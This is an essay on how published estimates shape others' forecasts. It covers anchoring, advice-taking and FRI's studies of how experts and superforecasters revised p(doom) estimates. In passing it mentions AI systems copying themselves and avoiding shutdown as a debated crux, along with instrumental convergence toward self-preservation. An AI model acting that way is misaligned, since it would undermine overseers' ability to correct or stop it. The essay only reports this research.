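Scientists' estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, show how long a published range can last. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel put climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C. *Is Seeking Certainty in Climate Sensitivity Measures Counterproductive* observes that later assessments kept reproducing this range, even though models became more sophisticated and much new evidence accumulated.

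Van der Sluijs and colleagues studied this persistence in 1998. According to Lahn's summary of their work in *Boundary Objects*, climate sensitivity began as a way to compare models. Modellers doubled the carbon dioxide in each model and compared the resulting warming. Reports for policymakers then used the range of results as shorthand for how much warming to expect. Bert Bolin, who chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), made it one of the key messages to governments at the first UN climate conference in 1995. Its use in policy encouraged scientists to treat sensitivity as a real property of the climate and try to measure it more precisely.

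Van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an "anchoring device" because it gave the policy debate a fixed scientific basis. They did not mean anchoring in the psychological sense. Such a range is awkward to change because outsiders may conclude that the science was unreliable.

The IPCC's 2007 report raised the lower end of its likely range for climate sensitivity to 2°C, and the next report returned it to 1.5°C. The 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

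Forty years of similar ranges could mean that assessors were reluctant to depart from a familiar one, or that the first panel had judged well. The best estimate from 2021 is exactly in the middle of the 1979 range, so if the old numbers influenced later assessors, their central value did not suffer. Any harm is more likely to have been in the width of the range, which was still 3 degrees in 2014 and had halved by 2021. Even that is uncertain, since Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*, reports the climate scientist Andrew Dessler's objection that an unchanged range can hide real progress in understanding the uncertainty.

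The range narrowed after scientists combined different kinds of evidence. A 2020 assessment used the physics of individual climate feedbacks, the temperature record since industrialisation and traces of ancient climates, and found all three hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C. *Climate Sensitivity* (Rice, 2025) shows that scientists still disagreed about that assessment five years later, but they could argue about measurements that did not depend on what earlier panels had said.

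### Forecasts that cannot be checked

Earnings forecasters find out every quarter how accurate they were, and climate scientists can compare their estimates with temperature records. People who publish a p(doom) are unlikely to get either kind of check on the extinction forecast itself, which changes what they gain from agreeing with others.

In the example of the two forecasters, observers judged ability partly by who was right. If the outcome never arrives, observers can only see whether the two agree, so being right no longer affects the second forecaster's reputation. They start by giving the second forecaster a 50% chance of being able, then raise it to 60% if the two forecasters agree or lower it to 33% if they disagree.

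The reward for departing from the consensus also differs. On Estimize, a bold forecast earned many points if it was right and lost many if it was wrong. A startling p(doom) can attract attention when it is published, and no later result will take that attention away. A researcher who mainly wants colleagues' respect may therefore have more reason to herd than an earnings forecaster, while someone who wants a large public audience may have more reason to exaggerate.

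It is also harder to find out which of these happens. The test that compares forecasts with outcomes cannot be run without outcomes. The revision test needs only the forecasts, but noise can distort its results. If a researcher lowers their p(doom) from 30% to 15% in a group whose median is 10%, we cannot tell from the revision alone whether they followed the group, found a better argument or lost confidence in a hunch.

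## Anchoring on a number seen before answering

Forecasters who move toward a published number may be learning from it or protecting their reputations. They may also be anchoring on it, which means moving toward it only because they saw it before they answered. Anchoring is hard to tell from learning because most numbers that people see carry some information. Psychologists therefore study anchoring with uninformative numbers, since people who move toward a number they know is random can't be learning from it.

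### A wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

*Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* describes the classic experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among people who got a 65.

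The anchoring index expresses this pull as a single number:

**anchoring index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)**

The index for the wheel of fortune is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if everyone repeated the number they had seen.

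Comparing a low-anchor group with a high-anchor group doesn't show which anchor shifted the answers. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman added a calibration group, who answered without seeing an anchor. They set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so both were numbers that some people would have given anyway. They also converted each anchored answer to its percentile among the calibration group's answers, which let them pool questions about quantities of very different sizes.

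The Many Labs 1 project, in which many research groups repeated well-known experiments, used some of the same questions. For one question, participants saw either the number 100 or the number 50,000, then estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day. According to *Ok Google*, the project replicated the bias toward the anchor.

That is good evidence that the effect is real, but questions like these are a weaker test than the wheel. Someone asked whether the number of births is above or below 50,000 may think the experimenter chose that number for a reason and treat it as a hint.

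### Why the source of the number matters

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If two groups' answers follow bell curves that far apart, a random member of the high-anchor group gives a higher answer than a random member of the low-anchor group about 72% of the time. The effect stayed large after Schley and Weingarten corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

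But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number. This suggests that part of the average effect comes from people taking the anchor as a hint, and that random numbers usually influence answers less than the wheel of fortune did. The effect was also smaller or absent when people saw the number only incidentally, without comparing it with the quantity in question. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

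*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* deliberately varied the conditions in a preregistered study of 1,968 people. Anchors had a weaker effect when they were less informative about the right answer, and a stronger effect when they were more extreme or when people had to keep something else in mind while answering. Paying people for accuracy made little or no difference, although Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis had found smaller effects in studies that paid. The metastudy is probably better evidence on this point because it was designed to test such causes, whereas a meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once. A page break between the anchor and the question also made little difference, so showing earlier estimates on one page of a survey and asking for the respondent's own on the next does little to prevent anchoring.

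Unlike a number spun on a wheel, a published p(doom) concerns the quantity being estimated and usually comes from someone who is supposed to know. These features should strengthen its influence on readers, but they also make it more reasonable for readers to be influenced. However, many people read such a figure in passing and never ask themselves whether the true value is higher or lower, which should weaken its influence. The average effect found in the laboratory could therefore overstate or understate the effect of published estimates.

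Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Suppose someone would find any p(doom) between 1% and 40% plausible. Starting from 90%, they might come down only as far as 40%. Starting from 0.1%, they might go up only to 1%. In the rival account, selective accessibility, considering whether the anchor could be right brings supporting evidence to mind. Someone who has just considered 90% would remember more of the ways AI could kill everyone, and those examples would influence their estimate. The metastudy's results fit adjustment better than selective accessibility.

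Earlier attempts to remove anchoring by warning people about it, and even telling them which way it would push their answers, failed. But *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, a randomised trial in which people judged pain after a wheel spin, found that anchoring depended on whether participants believed the number had influenced them. Both of the recent large analyses also found that debiasing attempts reduce the effect, so the earlier pessimism about debiasing was probably too strong.

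### Doctors who saw 1% or 90%

If the adjustment account is right, expertise should help protect people from anchoring. When someone knows that only values between 3% and 8% make sense, the number they see first can't change their answer much.

Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, tested anchoring in experts' probability estimates. They sent family doctors in Iowa a description of a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and shortness of breath, who might have a blood clot in the lung. Each doctor said whether the chance of a clot was greater or less than a given number, 1% for some and 90% for others, and then estimated the chance. The 191 doctors who replied estimated 23% on average after seeing 1%, and 53% after seeing 90%. The anchoring index is 30/89, or about 0.34, nearly the same as for the wheel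 of fortune.

The researchers assigned the numbers at random but did not tell the doctors, so some may have taken 90% as a hint. Still, a doctor has little reason to treat a number in a questionnaire as evidence about a patient whose symptoms and test results are on the same page. Brewer and colleagues also told some doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers and might contact them. This did not reduce the effect, so having to answer to an audience may not protect people who state a p(doom) in public from anchoring.

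In a parallel experiment, 81 HIV-positive patients estimated the chance that a partner would become infected after a condom broke. Those who first saw 1% gave an average estimate of 43%, and those who first saw 90% gave an average of 64%, for an anchoring index of 0.24. The comparison is loose because the two questions were different, but it provides no evidence that medical training reduced anchoring.

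Treatment choices did not differ between the two anchors for either doctors or patients, even though people who gave higher probabilities generally chose more aggressive treatment. An anchor can evidently change the number someone states without changing what they would do. Someone who says 10% instead of 3% after reading a headline might therefore support the same AI policies as before, in which case a rise in published p(doom) figures would be a poor guide to changes in policy support.

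Judging by more recent evidence, expertise probably weakens anchoring without removing it. *Anchoring Revisited*, from 2014, repeats the older view that anchoring does not depend on expertise or motivation. But IWM's *Influence of expertise on anchoring* describes a project at a German research institute that varies people's expertise experimentally, and its first results show that expertise reduces anchoring. In the metastudy, people who thought they knew more about a topic were also less affected.

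It is less obvious who counts as an expert on extinction. An AI researcher knows a lot about how the systems work, but that knowledge may not narrow the range of plausible probabilities much. AI researchers also lack the feedback doctors get when they learn whether some of their patients had a clot. The metastudy's finding also concerns what people believe they know, so it could mean that an anchor influences confident people less whether or not they are right.

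An organiser cannot yet pick a panel of people who will resist anchors. In *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) collected estimates from 96 studies on anchoring. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, which draws on more than 50,000 anchored estimates, Röseler and colleagues conclude that existing measures of a person's susceptibility are not dependable. Someone who resists one anchor may follow the next.

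### From 1% toward a published 10%

In an anchoring experiment, the number comes before people have formed an estimate. Experiments on advice reverse the order. Participants first write down an estimate, then see someone else's, and may revise their own. Researchers measure how far they move:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

The weight of advice runs from 0%, when a person ignores the advice, to 100%, when they adopt it completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. In the candy-jar networks, the people who moved part of the way toward their contacts' average also gave it a weight of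 37%.

In September 2026, as Axios reported, millions of people discovered that AI researchers put the odds of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Suppose a reader who had privately settled on 1% sees a published 10%. With a weight of 37%, the reader moves up by 0.37 × 9 = 3.3 percentage points, to 4.3%. The move is smaller if people average log-odds:

| How the source seems to the reader | Weight of advice | New estimate, averaging probabilities | New estimate, averaging log-odds |
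|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 32% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Neutral | 37% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| High quality | 48% | 5.3% | 3.1% |

Even the smallest of these changes doubles the reader's estimate. The real weight could be higher, since Bailey and colleagues found that people with neutral advisers took more advice on subjective or uncertain questions than on factual ones. It could be lower, because people who have argued about AI for years may be more attached to their estimates than participants are to their guesses about the distance between two cities.

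This doesn't mean the reader is making a mistake. Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 50% as rational when the two estimates are independent, and consider the usual weight too low. By that standard, the reader should have moved to 5.5%. But the standard fails if the published 10% and the reader's 1% are based on much the same evidence, or if the 10% is partly copied from an earlier figure.

Publication also makes the influence one-sided, because the person at 10% usually never hears of the reader's 1%. The reader goes up to 4.3%, the other estimate stays at 10%, and the average of the two rises from 5.5% to 7.2%. If the person at 10% had seen the reader's estimate and given it the same weight the reader gave theirs, they would have come down to 6.7%, and the average would have stayed at 5.5%.

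The same average weight can result from very different behaviour, a point that Soll and Larrick made and that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats. If a hundred readers all start at 1% and each gives the published 10% a weight of 37%, they all end at 4.3%. If 63 of them ignore it and 37 adopt it outright, the average weight is still 37% and the mean is still 4.3%, but the median stays at 1%. A survey that reported only medians would show a roughly fourfold rise in the first case and no change in the second.

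Researchers cannot tell from the size of a shift whether it came from anchoring or from taking advice. If the doctors' index of 0.34 also held for anchors of 1% and 10%, people who saw 10% would answer about 3 percentage points higher than people who saw 1%, almost exactly the shift that advice-taking would produce. To separate the two, a researcher would have to vary what people believe about where the number came from. Estimates should move less when people know the number came from a wheel than when they believe it came from a scientist, and any shift the wheel still causes is anchoring.

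### A percentage or "1 in X"

A question can push answers toward a range of numbers even when it contains nobody's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found an example in a public survey alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity. For the survey, FRI asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions.

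When they answered in percentages, their median for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. FRI then went back to the same group with a list of about ten events and their probabilities. The list included a coin landing on tails, at 1 in 2, a person's lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, at 1 in 300,000, and a random newborn becoming US president, at 1 in 10 million. This time, participants had to fill in the X in "1 in X":

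| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some later accounts give 1 in 30 million as the figure for extinction from any cause. FRI's own report gives it as the figure for extinction caused by AI, and so does Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

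No anchor in the doctors' experiment had nearly as large an effect. The answers to the two versions of the question would also support very different policies, since a 2% risk of extinction would justify enormous spending and a risk of 1 in 30 million might justify very little.

Karger explains this by saying that most people have no feel for small probabilities and often cannot tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI but, when pressed for a probability of extinction, gave something like 15%. Many people may want to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely, and then look for a number to match. 1% or 2% looks very small among percentages, though 2%, or 1 in 50, looks enormous next to the odds of being struck by lightning.

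The public's 2% lay between the tournament medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. This apparent agreement may come partly from the format, since all three groups answered in percentages. If that format keeps people from going much below 1%, it pushes everyone's estimates in the same direction, so their errors would be correlated even if no one had seen anyone else's figure.

### Two changes at once

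FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which of them lowered the estimates. Only two of the four possible combinations have a result:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | No result |
| "1 in X" | No result | 1 in 15 million |

People also answered the second version after they had already answered the first, and some may have thought again in between.

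A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suspected that the unlikely examples had lowered people's estimates more than the "1 in X" format had, and proposed testing this with two groups. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as a 0.00001% chance that a newborn becomes president. The other would see everyday events written as "1 in X", such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. Tiny estimates from only the first group would mean the examples were responsible, while tiny estimates from only the second would mean it was the format.

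FRI has tried part of this. Karger said in the interview that the institute repeated the question after removing the lowest-probability events from the list of examples, and that several people then chose the lowest number still on it. The removed events have no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone, so an answer that changes when they disappear looks like anchoring. But Karger points out that these people may only have meant that the risk was very low, and used the bottom of the list to say so. In that case their belief never changed, and neither the percentage nor the "1 in X" figure measured it well.

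Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to guess the chance that a given person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first said less than 1 in a million. After learning that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was around 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because Rodriguez could compare the two risks, and it is hard to think of a similarly close comparison for extinction by AI. Karger does not know whether such examples improve forecasts on average.

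Morris (2023) also says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about FRI's plans, that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight once asked about them. If so, the percentage answers may be too high simply because respondents were asked. But 1 in 30 million is not necessarily right either, since the survey may have replaced one bias with another.

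An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, thought the change of question would have affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Both points are reasonable and fit the evidence that knowledge weakens anchoring. However, the experts' existing views may have included numbers they first saw as percentages, and the organisers had also shown participants earlier risk estimates.

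Another commenter replied that "less" could still mean a large effect, since the public's estimates fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. If superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction from AI fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 260,000. If the experts' 3% fell by a factor of 10,000, it would become about 1 in 330,000. These reductions are hypothetical, but the experts could be far less affected than the public and still end up with a very low p(doom).

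As of September 2024, FRI had not asked experts or superforecasters the second version of the question. It had begun a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, so that researchers could check which question formats produce the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats are more accurate than others. Using the best of them for extinction would still require assuming that people misjudge an unprecedented event in the same way as one that happens every year.

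## What happened when groups exchanged AI risk estimates

In laboratory experiments, people who see a stranger's estimate move their own a little over a third of the way toward it. Three projects have let people exchange estimates of AI risk, along with their reasons, over weeks or months. The organisers of two of these projects reported how far participants' estimates moved, and in both cases they hardly moved.

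### Four stages of a tournament

FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. They debated 59 questions about dangers to humanity and saw more of each other's work at every stage, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains:

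| Stage | Whose forecasts and arguments participants saw |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody else's |
| 2 | Those of a group of their own type, either superforecasters or experts |
| 3 | Those of a merged group of superforecasters and experts |
| 4 | Those of the other merged groups as well |

In the first stage, participants gave forecasts close to their own impressions, although the organisers' materials listed some earlier risk estimates. In the last stage, they gave their overall views. Everyone went through the same stages, so no comparison group spent the four months thinking alone. Even if the forecasts had changed a lot, it would have been hard to tell how much of the change came from other people's influence and how much from the extra time.

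FRI wanted participants to persuade each other and gave prizes for good written explanations. Rewarding accuracy was harder. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback makes forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk. For the long-run questions, FRI therefore rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

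Rewards of this kind can favour herding. Suppose a participant believes the risk is 20% but expects the group's median to be 3%. If everyone gives a single number and earns more the closer it is to the median, this participant should say 3%. Everyone else who expects 3% should do the same, and the group will then report a median of 3% even if nobody believes it. The tournament limited this problem by asking for people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's. But participants still had a reason to study each other's numbers, and someone who has just written down 3% as the group's likely answer may anchor on it.

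The same pressure returns if readers treat the people who best predicted others' forecasts as the best judges of risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. If people generally assume that others think as they do, those near the middle of a group will find its median easiest to predict. Ranking people by these predictions would then favour opinions near the median, whether or not they are right.

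The final medians for 2100 were far apart. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a fall to below 5,000 people:

| Caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues report that neither group had materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for sharing their best arguments.

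A gap this wide is evidence against strong herding across the tournament. If the rewards and discussion had pulled everyone toward one number, the two medians would have ended up close together. Herding within each group is still possible, because participants spent the second stage among people of their own type. The final medians can't show whether the experts reached figures near 3% independently or by following each other.

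### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and more time. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it, and a peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is close to the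 usual meaning of "doom" in p(doom). The organisers found the concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which the two summarised each other's views. Together they looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 candidates. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might make this century unusually important, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists on AI risk.

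| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so whether they moved toward the concerned participants depends on which average is used. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one only corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

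If each camp had given the other's median the 37% weight that people typically give a neutral adviser, the result would have looked very different:

| Median | Start | Actual end | End with a weight of 37%, averaging probabilities | End with a weight of 37%, averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 15.8% | 3.7% |

On the log-odds scale, the sceptics' median moved about 3% of the way towards the concerned group's median, and the concerned group's median moved about 5% of the way towards the sceptics'. A group's median can shift differently from its members' estimates, so these percentages are only rough measures of how much weight people gave each other's views.

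Even the 5% overstates the effect of the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave policy news as the reason. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to respond. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public opinion that culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures". Of the other three, one cited how often other species had died out after humans arose, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

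The participant who halved their estimate was influenced by other people's views but moved away from them. Prominent people had said they were worried, which made governments more likely to act and a catastrophe less likely. A published warning can therefore lower someone's p(doom), and a researcher who looks only for movement toward the published figures would miss this influence.

### What 272 experts saw between rounds

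The largest recent exchange used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the group's anonymous answers between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

The experts first rated 24 kinds of AI risk in September 2025, skipping those outside their expertise. In October and November they could revise their ratings after seeing histograms of the group's answers, other experts' anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, some of them written by AI. The form was already filled in with each expert's earlier answers.

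Saeri and colleagues value the method partly because it reduces conformity and the influence of status. Anonymity should help with status, since nobody knows whether a comment comes from a student or a professor. But a histogram still shows where most answers fall, much like the graph shown to some of the Zurich students, whose answers converged a great deal. The pre-filled answers discourage convergence, because keeping an old rating takes no effort. An expert who changed nothing may have considered and rejected the other answers, or may just have clicked through to the next page.

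Saeri and colleagues report the panel's final estimates, but not how far its medians or spread changed between rounds, so readers cannot tell whether the exchange brought the experts closer together. The data are public, so other researchers may be able to work this out, but they would have to allow for the 58 experts who left early, because a median can shift when people drop out even if nobody changes their mind.

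By the end, the experts agreed more on some ratings than others. They rated how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. The experts reached consensus on 81% of ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those described as moderate. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since a median of 5 already requires about half the experts to have answered 5.

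The experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, the highest being more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies took no further measures, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of harm at that level from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. A large financial loss alone would count, so this figure is not a p(doom). The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical frequency to consult, such as AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. They may have started even further apart on these risks, but the exchange did not bring them to a common view.

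Some written comments suggest that seeing other people's reasons can also provoke resistance. After reading the claim that bias in AI systems comes from choices about data and training, one expert used the next round to call it "a mere hand-waving argument". Another argued in the next round that some of the panel had overlooked how often users deliberately provoke toxic content.

### Why the two camps stayed apart

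Many readers of the tournament's results suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other enough. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one forecaster, Damien Laird, who noticed that people wrote fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Another, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why AI was "underhyped" because he had almost forgotten that some smart people thought recent advances were mostly hype. Participants also had 59 questions to discuss and had to divide their attention among AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

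The adversarial collaboration was partly a test of this explanation. Its participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on AI alone, and the two camps remained about as far apart as before. Although the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, the concerned group's median estimate moved further. In a final survey, each side could describe the other's main arguments much as the other side did.

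A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's overview of the project pointed out that the sceptics had left one of the concerned side's arguments out of those summaries, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Only one of the concerned participants had put it that way, so the omission is minor. A more serious concern is that people may be able to summarise an argument without fully appreciating its strength. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks, and call their evidence against shallow engagement moderate.

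Limited engagement with the arguments may explain more of the disagreement among AI experts in general than it did between the two camps in the collaboration. Field found that only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Both camps discussed this idea at length. A debate that didn't change their minds might therefore still change the minds of experts who have never heard the argument.

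Some participants had good reason not to change their estimates. The sceptics came from the tournament, where they had already spent months with experts who were more worried than they were, so their initial estimate of 0.10% already took those experts' views into account. Changing it again because the same kind of people repeated the same arguments would have been double counting. We can therefore learn little from the project about what happens when someone sees a high p(doom) for the first time.

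A consistent person with a very low estimate also can't expect it to rise much. Someone at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Even a sceptic who took the debate seriously should have expected that their estimate would probably change little.

None of this explains why two well-informed camps stay 20 points apart when each knows what the other thinks. If they trusted each other's judgment as much as their own, both should have moved a long way. Karger and colleagues find the similar deadlock in the tournament puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would. They find it less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and do this more when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. Strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme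 forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. Those forecasts would also make sense if the proponents sincerely believed that the danger was decades away.

Team identity could have the same effect. Field says the online debate over existential risk has begun to turn tribal, and the design of both FRI projects may have encouraged this. The tournament had people discuss the questions with their own type before they met the other, and the collaboration sorted its participants into two named camps. Some adopted the labels and wrote about the errors of the "risk-concerned team". One sceptic who did so also objected to the labels, saying that someone with a low estimate could be concerned about risk too. The moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative, but most participants in both camps were satisfied with the other side.

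Only the concerned group's median fell noticeably, although a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's overview thought that side had more to lose by changing its mind. The commenter argued that people who work on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster could go from 0.1% to 2% and lose little. This is plausible, but neither project measured how strongly people identified with their side, so nobody can say how much identity affected the results.

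The clearest sign of influence was among peers. For each camp, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would take such a change as evidence of surprising new information, though some may defer to their peers. Participants expected to follow people they already trusted, but they barely moved toward the opposing camp. Estimates could therefore be strongly correlated within each camp even if the camps ignore each other.

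The best-documented explanation is that the two sides really expect different things. They agreed that AI will probably surpass human cognitive performance at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI taking over as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years and the sceptics gave 30%, so timing accounts for much of the gap between their estimates for 2100.

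The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted to see demonstrations of danger. The concerned participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. No single event before 2030 seemed likely to settle the disagreement. One of the most useful questions for narrowing it was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

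### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Holding out against other people's arguments is a virtue only if one's own view is better, and some of the tournament's questions now have answers. Counting each part of a question separately, it had 172, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

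| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters would have done better on all four AI questions if they had moved toward the experts, but on climate technology the experts would have done better by moving toward the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for the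 superforecasters and 0.60 million for the experts. The experts expected more change in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Nobody knew in 2022 which group should move toward the other on each subject.

Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. This weakens another argument from the comments on the adversarial collaboration, that a case is probably poor if it fails to persuade people with excellent track records. The superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions with answers within two years. On AI benchmarks, they were wrong to resist the experts' more optimistic view of progress.

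The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. There was weak evidence that the median beat the first rule, but none that it beat the second. Many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules.

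Averaging the two groups' forecasts helped little where both had made the same mistake. On the Mathematical Olympiad, the midpoint of their probabilities is about 5.5%. With success coded as 1, this midpoint has a squared error of 0.894, while the average squared error of the two groups is 0.895. The difference of 0.001 is the groups' diversity. Their probabilities differed fourfold, but both were so far below the truth that averaging them barely reduced the error.

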